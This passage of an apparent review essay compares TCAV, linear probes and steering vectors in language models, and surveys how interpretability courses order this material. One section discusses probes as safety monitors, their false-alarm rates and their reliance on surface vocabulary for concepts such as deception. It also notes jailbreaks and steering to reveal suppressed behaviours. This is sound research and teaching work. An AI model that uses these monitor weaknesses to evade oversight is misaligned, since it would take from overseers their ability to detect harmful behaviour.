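Researchers may disagree partly because they try to control different behaviours. Prompting a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge is easier than prompting it to hallucinate. In Panickssery and colleagues' test, a system prompt for hallucination had almost no effect, while the steering vector raised the probability of hallucination from 0.54 to 0.78. The vector alone beat the prompt alone on only four of the seven behaviours, though. Researchers who propose a steering method also have more reason to tune the vector than to look for the best prompt, and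 Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might exist. On TruthfulQA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, steering based on the same amount of data scored 43.5%, and combining the two scored 51.4%.

Wu and colleagues' comparison is the better evidence for concepts that are easy to name, since it used the same test for every method. Steering can still be useful for safety because users can sometimes get around instructions in a prompt with jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Panickssery and colleagues also suggest using vectors to look for weaknesses. If a small amount of steering brings back a behaviour that training was meant to remove, the behaviour may also appear in ordinary use.

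A student trained on TCAV should find the detection results reassuring, because a direction learned from 144 examples detected most concepts very well. The steering results would probably surprise them, since nothing in the TCAV procedure suggests that two equally accurate directions could have such different effects when added to the model.

### Predicting whether a vector will work

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes an early test of reliability by Tan and colleagues (2024), who applied CAA to Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. The vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant portion of inputs, partly because the models were biased towards certain answers, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. Vectors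 had smaller effects when extra instructions changed the prompt.

Braun's master's thesis looks for the causes in 36 of the same datasets, with 250 pairs of examples per vector and 500 test prompts. For each prompt, Braun measured how steering changed the gap between the logits of the two answers, and reported the share of prompts on which the gap moved the wrong way. This measure is very close to the complement of a TCAV score, but uses a full steering step instead of an infinitesimal one. Students who have learned TCAV are therefore well prepared to ask what share of inputs a vector helps, which an average effect can hide.

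Vectors were more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose one pair gives a difference of (3, 4) and another gives (3, −4). Their average is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with each of them, so the vector represents neither pair well. In Braun's tests, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer prompts when the dataset had a higher average similarity. More data doesn't necessarily help, since most vectors changed little after about 150 pairs.

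Braun also built vectors from seven styles of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the only direction for a behaviour such as corrigibility.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets, seven of them about safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

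SNR = |*v*|² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

Here *v* is the difference in means, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the neurons. Steerability is the average rate at which the logit gap between the two answers grows as α increases. The correlation between SNR and steerability was 0.76 overall, and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models. Controlling for differences between datasets lowered it only to 0.74, as did controlling for differences between layers. SNR accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability, so it is a helpful screening test but leaves a lot unexplained.

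To find out why it works, they created artificial activations with a known feature direction and many other features as noise. The SNR closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but was hardly related to how much the features overlapped. The evidence from real models is only correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so a vector with a high SNR could still make generated text less fluent.

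This finding is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result that an accurate probe can steer badly, because the two studies answer different questions. Bhattarai and Alhanai asked which behaviours a single method could steer, while Wu and colleagues compared different directions for the same concept.

SNR also differs from classifier accuracy. Suppose the means of two groups differ by 0.2 on one neuron, which has a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each group, and are equal on a second neuron, which has a variance of 1 in each group. A classifier can separate the groups perfectly using the first neuron, but the SNR is only 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. A student would be right to measure separation before steering, but high held-out accuracy alone is the wrong measure because it can come from a difference that is tiny compared with the rest of the activation.

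### Probes as monitors

Monitoring a model with a probe doesn't require choosing how to push its activations. Panickssery and colleagues show how the same vector can be used for both monitoring and steering. They compared the refusal vector with the activation at each token of an answer to a request for help hacking a friend's Instagram account. Activations had a positive component along the vector at phrases like "I cannot help" and a negative one at the words describing the hack. This is an illustration without an error rate, but it shows how a monitor could locate the part of a text that raised an alarm.

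The harder problem is that most text a monitor checks is harmless. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% of the texts contained it. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For the linear probes, F1 fell from about 0.91 on balanced data to between 0.68 and 0.73. These scores are somewhat generous because Wu and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest F1.

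An F1 of about 0.7 could mean that a probe catches 25 of 36 harmful texts and raises 11 false alarms among roughly 3,600 harmless ones. If only one text in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 69 correct alarms and 3,000 false ones per million texts. The probe might still be useful for selecting texts for a slower, more careful check, but not for blocking users automatically.

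A probe can also detect a concept from superficial clues. In Wu and colleagues' test, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.940 for the linear probe on the model's activations. For many of the 500 concepts, most of the probe's success may therefore reflect vocabulary. This matters for concepts like deception, because a liar can use the same words as an honest speaker. Reports of a safety probe's accuracy should compare it with that of a word-counting classifier on the same data.

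A model can also give a wrong answer when a probe can read the right one from its activations. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied six small models that answer questions about traffic scenes. They used a driving simulator to create sets of images that differed in only one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present. Linear probes could detect an object's presence from the middle of the image encoder through to the last language layer, but in some cases the model still answered incorrectly.

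Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, the activations don't encode the concept linearly. Failures to identify which way an object faced were often perceptual. Concepts also became harder to read from the activations as objects got further away, which is a safety concern for driving. The distinction helps a developer decide whether to improve the image encoder or the way the language model uses its output.

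The simulated street images are a version of TCAV's concept sets with much tighter control, and a student who has struggled with backgrounds in concept photographs will see the appeal. This control makes the probe's result easy to interpret, but it also makes the test unlike real traffic. A pedestrian probe that works on simulated streets must be tested separately on real streets, just as a truth probe trained on plain statements must be tested on negations.

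### Emotions, and people who judge the result

Li's textbook chapter gives "happiness" as an example of an abstract concept that would need more data for TCAV. For language models, the cost of examples is no longer much of an obstacle. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example, or under a cent for a set of 144. But generated stories about happy people may still share words, settings and endings, just as photographs of happy people might all show parties.

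Some evidence suggests that people notice the effects of emotion vectors. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Diallo and colleagues in which 190 people rated text from a language model steered with six emotions at eight strengths. Stronger steering significantly changed how intense five of the six emotions seemed. Beyond a certain strength, the text became steadily less coherent.

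Steering can make a model's writing sound more emotional, which is more than the textbook would lead students to expect. The ratings don't show whether the model uses the same direction without steering, or whether a direction for happiness captures the emotion rather than a cheerful style. One could test the second question by steering the model on a task where the emotion and the style differ, such as describing a happy character in a flat, formal tone.

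Labarta and colleagues also interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering. They asked them to try to fix two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the first, words written on an object overrode what the picture showed. In the second, changing a man to a woman shifted the predicted job towards lower-status work. Participants first saw only which internal components contributed to a prediction, then got controls for turning those components up or down.

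All eight participants began testing their ideas by intervening, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on how plausible an explanation sounded. Steering always came second, so practice with the task may explain some of this change. They also worried about ripple effects and whether a correction for one image would work on others.

Every participant corrected both faults, even when they hadn't identified the fault or the component responsible. Steering is a better test of a concept than a convincing set of example pictures, but a student can adjust a control until the answer comes out right without knowing what the control does. Students can check whether they understand it by predicting which answers should change and which should stay the same before they apply the same adjustment to new inputs.

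## How interpretability courses order the material, and what is known about learning

Several universities now teach probing and steering in courses on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. Instructors who have published their materials differ considerably on whether to include TCAV and whether to teach it before or after the methods used on language models.

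### Steering first, with TCAV four weeks later

In spring 2026, Northeastern University (2026) ran Neural Mechanics, a graduate course in which small teams try to write a publishable paper on how language models represent a concept from outside computer science. Each team has a doctoral student from the relevant field, one or more machine learning students and a mentor from the university's Bau Lab. Week 1 covers the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of a model into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Week 2 covers steering, and week 4 covers the geometry of representations. Week 6 covers probes, and its two readings are the TCAV paper and Hewitt and Liang's paper on control tasks.

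In the assignment for Northeastern University's *Week 2*, students build a steering vector as a difference in means from 10 to 20 pairs of prompts. They try early, middle and late layers, then steer at least five test prompts in both directions. They must report how steering strength affects text quality and whether steering has side effects. None of the explainability textbooks and lecture notes gives students this practice.

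The instructors give one practical reason for steering so early. A concept that steers well will make the rest of the semester more productive, so a team whose first concept doesn't respond well should try another from its list. This is good advice for people with 14 weeks to produce a paper, but it means that teams drop most of the concepts that fail to steer. By week 3, most teams will be working on a concept that behaves like a direction, and the claim that concepts are directions will seem better supported to them than it is.

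The week's reading also has a small error that a student could find by hand. To illustrate superposition, it places three features in two dimensions at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and describes them as nearly orthogonal if sparse. Sparsity makes it rare for features to be on together, but the third direction is still 45 degrees from each of the others. When only the third feature is on, the other two therefore both get a score of 0.71.

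In week 6 of Neural Mechanics, *Probing* (2026) defines the method with illustrations from the TCAV paper. Students define a concept by labelled examples, train a classifier on half of them and measure its accuracy on the other half. Held-out accuracy is therefore part of the definition, though the five explainability texts don't mention it. According to a later slide, "TCAV adds a bit of causality" because it measures how the output changes when the activation moves along the probe's direction. This modest claim seems about right, since a concept can get a perfect TCAV score without appearing in a single image.

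The slides then turn to the Othello model. Students see that linear probes did badly and non-linear ones did well, and have to work out what went wrong before the lecture moves on to control tasks. In questions included throughout the slides, students ask whether TCAV extends to language models, where the concept examples should come from, whether a probe can handle an abstract concept like "beautiful", and how to choose a control task. These questions may show what readers who already know some interpretability still find unclear about TCAV.

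### One week, two orders

Bau Lab's *Tutorial* for the same topic presents the material the other way round. It starts with linear probes, goes on to controls and pitfalls, and adds TCAV at the end as an extension. Its most useful idea is to compare the result of a probe with the result of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes:

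| | Patching changes the output | Patching has no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Probe succeeds** | Information present and used | Information present but not used for this task |
| **Probe fails** | Information used, but not linearly readable | Information absent, or the search is in the wrong place |

A student who fills in this grid for one concept will understand the difference between detecting a concept in a model and showing that the model depends on it.

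The tutorial's treatment of controls is weaker. In its "selectivity test", students run a trained probe on a different concept and should see chance accuracy, which doesn't match Hewitt and Liang's definition of selectivity or the one in the slides. In its random-label test, they train a probe on shuffled labels and treat high accuracy as a sign of overfitting. With a few hundred examples and 768 numbers per activation, the result depends mainly on whether they measure accuracy on the training examples or on held-out ones, so it is weak evidence about the probe.

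The section on TCAV contains two more mistakes. It says that TCAV, unlike probes, needs no labels, but sorting sentences into polite and rude is labelling them. Much like the explainability texts, it also says that a TCAV score of 0.82 means 82% of the examples use the concept.

But the tutorial also recommends steering along the CAV to check that behaviour changes as predicted, and removing that direction to see what breaks. This takes students straight from TCAV to steering. They will need to interpret the result carefully, because a CAV that fails to steer may only be a poor steering vector for a concept the model does use. Students on this course computed difference-in-means vectors in week 2 and could try both kinds of vector on the same examples.

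Patching is listed under week 4 in the tutorial and week 5 in the course schedule. The order has probably changed at least once, so it is weak evidence of any theory behind it.

### Professor X and the final exam

Stanford first offered CS 221M in spring 2026 and received more than 200 applications, far more than the staff had expected. According to the *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, the course emphasizes causal methods and large language models. Three quarters of the grade comes from a project in which students re-create a key figure from a published paper and explain it clearly enough for a classmate to follow.

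The slides for *Probes*, a second-week lecture in CS 221M, go from the logit lens to principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which activations vary most), then to supervised probes and finally to steering with a difference in means. Students do a coding exercise at each stage. The slides never mention TCAV. They move from probes to steering with a story about a professor who wants more students to pass the final exam.

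Students who pass tend to have handed in more assignments and to have higher average grades, and students who hand in more work tend to get better grades. Professor X fits a logistic regression to predict who passes from these two measures, and its weight vector points towards higher grades and *fewer* assignments. Should the professor tell students to skip their homework?

The slides give no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Passing students average 1 standard deviation above failing students in grades and 0.5 above them in assignments, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.8 within each group. The best linear classifier then gives grades and assignments weights in the ratio 2 to −1. Among students with the same grade, those who passed handed in 0.3 standard deviations less work on average, perhaps because they needed less practice to reach that grade. The negative weight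 helps the professor predict who will pass, but telling students to hand in fewer assignments would be terrible advice.

The difference in means is (1, 0.5). Adding it to the average failing student gives the average passing student, who has better grades and has done more work. The slides call this an example of "activation transport". Moving the same distance in grades along the classifier's arrow adds (1, −0.5) instead, which gives a student with high grades and few assignments, and hardly any such students exist. The geometry is the same as in the stripes and brightness example, where the classifier subtracted one neuron from another, but this example needs no matrices and most people will see at once that the result is absurd.

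The story is less convincing as an argument about causes. One of the slides' two conclusions is that correlation isn't causation, so probes don't inform causal interventions. But a difference in means is also a correlation. If diligent students both hand in more work and pass more exams, forcing everyone to hand in more may achieve nothing, and giving everyone higher grades will certainly achieve nothing. The difference in means at least moves students to a combination that really occurs. Finding out whether this changes the outcome takes an experiment, which is much quicker to run on a language model than on a class.

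The conclusion about probes is also too sweeping, since probe accuracy helped Li and colleagues choose where to steer LLaMA-7B.

### Probes without TCAV

ARENA is a free curriculum for people who want to work on AI safety. In its interpretability chapter, students build a transformer from scratch, take an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, and then study linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders, in that order, according to Classmethod's blog post *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*.

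The probe exercises date from February 2026. Their author announced them on LessWrong in *New ARENA material*, which says that students replicate Marks and Tegmark's work on true and false statements, along with a study that used probes to detect deception. The announcement recommends only the transformer exercises as a prerequisite for all the new sets and doesn't mention TCAV. *ARENA visual explainers*, an unofficial companion, compares differences in means with logistic regression for this material and describes patching as the stronger test.

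The exercises' author also says that one aim is to teach scepticism about ways this kind of research can fail. In a later set, for instance, students get a steering experiment that doesn't work and have to find out why. This addresses the weakness in Northeastern's week 2, where a team that can't steer with its concept is encouraged to move on to another.

Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, covers the whole subject in one lecture of a course on building systems with language models. The lecture goes through circuits, the logit lens, probes with control tasks, sparse autoencoders, patching and steering, in that order. Minneker ranks five kinds of evidence from lowest to highest: behavioural tests, the logit lens, probes with control tasks, activation patching, and path patching (which traces the effect of one component on another). TCAV isn't in the ranking, and it would be hard to place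 because it measures dependence without an actual intervention.

| | Neural Mechanics | CS 221M | ARENA | Minneker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Order** | Steering, geometry, patching, probes | Probes, then steering | Probes, then steering | Probes, patching, steering |
| **TCAV** | With probes, in week 6 | Not in the probe slides | Not in the announcement | Absent |
| **Main warning about probes** | Memorisation, and presence without use | Poor guide to interventions | Patching is a stronger test (unofficial companion) | Presence without use |
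| **Student work** | A research paper | Re-creating a published figure | Coding exercises of one to two days | Short activities in class |

### Three places to put TCAV

The instructors don't explain in these materials why they included TCAV or left it out, so the arguments below are not theirs.

The best argument for starting with TCAV is that students can see what they are doing. They choose the photographs, so they know what the concept set contains. When a CAV goes wrong, they can sort images by how closely they match it and find the cause, such as window blinds or a patch of grass. They don't have to choose a token or construct an output score, and the result is a single number. Collecting two sets of examples and a random baseline also gives them practice in experimental design, which is hard for beginners.

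In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report this difficulty from a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on a language model. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of interesting behaviour with their own prompts. One of them wrote a prompt that listed pairs like "king: queen" and "actor: actress" and ended with "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in the middle layers before the model settled on the start of what was probably "copilot", but the student couldn't see how to draw firm conclusions about the model in general. Students could easily ask a question and write one prompt, but they struggled to turn it into an experiment. A unit on TCAV would require them to define a concept with many examples and compare it with chance before claiming anything.

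Teaching TCAV inside a unit on probes has a different advantage. The student trains one classifier and uses it to test both whether a concept is readable in a layer and whether the class score depends on it. If the answers differ, the student learns why probe accuracy isn't evidence that the model uses the concept. Control tasks belong in the same unit because they show that even the first answer can be wrong. The disadvantage is the time this takes. Northeastern gives probes one lecture and one session of project updates, and the errors in the tutorial suggest that details are easy to get wrong when there is so much to cover.

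The argument for leaving TCAV out is that students learn best what they practise. Someone who needs to monitor or steer a language model has to choose tokens and layers, build contrasting prompts, set a steering strength and judge generated text, and TCAV gives practice in only some of this. Professor X teaches the difference between a classifier's weights and a difference in means in a few minutes. Teaching TCAV with images of zebras also leaves less time for language models. Without TCAV, students would mainly miss the directional derivative, which helps them understand why a small push and a large one can have opposite effects, but an instructor could teach that on a language model with the logit of a single word.

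Going straight to language models may be harder than it looks, though. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that compared interactive lessons on four topics with static versions and with no lesson. Interactive lessons improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. Scores on language models fell in every group, including the one with no lesson, so the lessons may not have caused the drop. Still, the result does not support the idea that beginners learn about language models easily by playing with them.

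### What studies of teaching have measured

No published study appears to have tested whether learning TCAV prepares students for probing or steering. The closest research may be under way at Northeastern University, which invited students in its Neural Mechanics course to join a study of its learning outcomes. The course page does not describe the study's design or report any results. If the study covers only that class, it can show what students learned but not whether another order would have worked better, because everyone took the topics in the same order.

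The most relevant experiment so far is by Lincroft and colleagues, who built a browser tool that lets people without a research background use the logit lens and activation patching by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. They randomly assigned 61 adults with no formal background in AI to use either this tool or Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how language models are built. Everyone then took the same 13-question test.

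| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

Scores were 1.22 questions higher with Transformer Explainer than with PatchLens, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. Lincroft and colleagues calculate that a study of this size could reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.20 questions, and they rightly don't claim that either tool is better or that the two are equal.

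The test covered only what both tools could teach, such as the fact that a model produces one token at a time, and had no questions about patching. A comparison of a TCAV unit with a probing unit would face the same problem. A test of only the shared content would miss what is distinctive about each unit, and a test of one unit's content would favour the students who took that unit. The fairest solution is a new task that neither group has practised.

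People in the PatchLens group rated their understanding slightly higher although they answered fewer questions correctly. Within each group, people with higher ratings did tend to score higher, so the ratings aren't worthless. But using them to choose between the tools would have been misleading, and other studies that rely on self-ratings could have the same problem.

Evaluations of courses about AI often rely on participants' self-ratings. *We Are AI* (2025), an evaluation of a course on responsible AI for the general public, found that average self-rated understanding rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in one summer class, but only 12 people completed both surveys. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) reports that 74% of 145 people preferred the tool to a blog post, which doesn't show that they learned more from it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*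 (2026) provides even weaker evidence. In the acknowledgements, the author credits ARENA with helping them understand probes, which is encouraging for ARENA but is only one person's experience.

Asking students to explain something in their own words is more informative. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 first-year computing students in Finland explained how and why language models produce strange or wrong text, before and after training a small model themselves. The researchers sorted the explanations into eight types. An instructor teaching concept vectors could similarly ask why a probe with 95% accuracy might detect something the model never uses. Without a comparison group, however, a before-and-after design can't rule out that some improvement came from answering the same question twice.

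### The general and the tumour

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people who learn to solve one problem can solve another with the same structure. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while weak rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

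Before seeing the puzzle, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that a large force would set off the explosives but small groups can pass. The general divides the army, sends each group down a different road, and has them all arrive together.

Few people made the connection unaided. *10.6 Problem-Solving by Analogy*, an open textbook chapter, reports that in this line of research about 10% of people solved the medical puzzle without the story, 30% after reading it, and between 75% and 92% when told to use the story as a hint. In one experiment, participants memorised the story along with two unrelated ones. Far fewer used it without the hint than with it, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap.

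A student could therefore know TCAV well and still not think of it when a lecturer introduces linear probes, because the examples are now sentences instead of photographs of zebras and the classifier has a new name. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that novices in subjects like statistics and programming often use one example problem to solve another, but that spontaneous transfer is much rarer when the problems come from different domains and look dissimilar. TCAV and probing belong to the same field and share most of their mathematics, so the connection should be easier to see than the one between the fortress and tumour problems, though how much easier is unknown.

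An instructor or an explainability textbook could explain in one sentence that a CAV is the weight vector of a linear probe. Northeastern's slides effectively make this connection by using TCAV's pictures to define probing.

For steering, the hint needs more careful wording. Gick and Holyoak also found less transfer when the story's problem differed substantially from the medical one, even though the story's solution would have worked. The best way to compute the vector also differs between TCAV and steering, so telling students that "a CAV is a steering vector" would lead them to add the classifier's weights to the model's activations. A better hint would be to collect two sets of examples, as in TCAV, but to subtract one set's average activation from the other's instead of training a classifier.

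### Solving a problem or learning to solve it

In their 1999 review *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz argue that tests like Gick and Holyoak's are too harsh. They call the usual method "sequestered problem solving" because participants work alone, without books, colleagues or a chance to try something and revise it. Few jobs impose these conditions. Bransford and Schwartz would also measure "preparation for future learning", meaning how well people learn something new when they have the resources.

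Their example is a study in which fifth graders and college students wrote plans to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group's plans would have worked. None of the college students mentioned that chicks might imprint on the people who feed them. When asked what they would want to find out, the fifth graders asked questions such as how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students were much more likely to ask about predators, ecosystems and the specialists they would need. The college students seemed better prepared to learn, although their plans hadn't shown it. They were also years older, so the study can't show which part of their education made the difference.

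Because of this distinction, two people who test the value of teaching TCAV in different ways could reach opposite verdicts and both be right. A student who has studied only image classifiers will probably do badly if asked to steer a language model without help. But the same student might learn steering in half the usual time, or ask better questions about it, such as what the negative examples were and whether the effect holds for most inputs.

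The review also reports that concrete examples help people learn at first, but that knowledge tied too closely to one context transfers badly and using several contexts helps. An instructor could therefore begin a TCAV unit with the zebra example repeated in every textbook, then move to a CAV for polite requests in a small language model. Bransford and Schwartz add that many apparent failures of transfer happen because people never learned the original material properly, so poor transfer after one lecture on TCAV would be weak evidence against teaching it.

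### A test that an instructor could run

An experiment could randomly assign students who know linear algebra and Python, but no interpretability, to three lessons of equal length:

- TCAV on an image classifier, with a lab
- probes and steering on a language model, with a lab
- an unrelated programming topic

Comparing TCAV with the unrelated topic would show whether it prepares students at all, and comparing it with the language-model lesson would show what they give up by spending the time on images. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) used a similar control, comparing a 45-minute lesson on writing prompts with an ordinary lesson of the same length on tracing code. Its recruitment materials didn't mention that there were different lessons, which is worth copying because students who know they are in the control group may not try as hard.

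All three groups would then get the same unfamiliar task. Suppose they receive a small language model and 200 messages, half of them urgent, and nearly all the urgent ones contain an exclamation mark. They have to:

1. Train a probe for urgency and predict how it will do on messages without exclamation marks.
2. Find out whether the model uses the information when it suggests how soon to reply.
3. Make the model's replies sound more urgent, choosing a direction and a strength, and report how many prompts improved and what else changed.

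An instructor could also ask students whether to discard a direction as a steering vector if it separates the two groups only slightly better than chance. In Gemma, Sadeghi and Becker found that the difference-in-means direction for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, where guessing gives 0.5, but adding it changed the model's behaviour. Students who assume that a good steering vector must also be a good probe would discard this direction.

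Half of each group would do the task with no help. The other half would first spend an hour studying a short guide to probes and steering, because Schwartz suggested in a talk that a test of preparation should include resources and a chance to learn. Some of the TCAV students could also get a one-sentence hint that a CAV is a probe's weight vector. If the hint alone closes most of the gap on probing, adding that sentence to textbooks would be an easy remedy.

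In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a semester-long trial in a computing course, students took the immediate test at home with access to chatbots and a delayed test about six weeks later on paper, under supervision. A current chatbot could probably do much of the urgency task, so a test of what students understand also needs supervision. *Two Approaches for Programming Education in the Domain of Graphics* (2025) skipped the pre-test because taking one can teach students, and relied on randomly assigning a large number of students to make the groups comparable. This is risky with fewer students. In Lincroft and colleagues' experiment, the two groups differed noticeably in their interest in AI beforehand. A short pre-test on linear algebra and Python would measure students' useful background without teaching them anything about probes.

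The main obstacle is finding enough students. The smallest difference a study can detect shrinks with the square root of its size. If scores varied as much as in Lincroft and colleagues' experiment, detecting a difference of one question out of 13, instead of 2.20, would require about 61 × 2.2² ≈ 295 people for two groups, or roughly 440 for three. Splitting the groups again by guide or hint would require more people. Few interpretability courses are that big, so the full experiment would need several universities or a large introductory course.

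Instructors of a smaller course could still gain some evidence by randomising the order of two weeks. Half the students would study TCAV first and probes second, and the other half would do the reverse. All students would do a short unfamiliar task after each week. Instructors could use the first task to compare TCAV with probes as preparation, and the second to see whether the order mattered. Every student would get both lessons, and instructors who use the same tasks could pool their results over several years.
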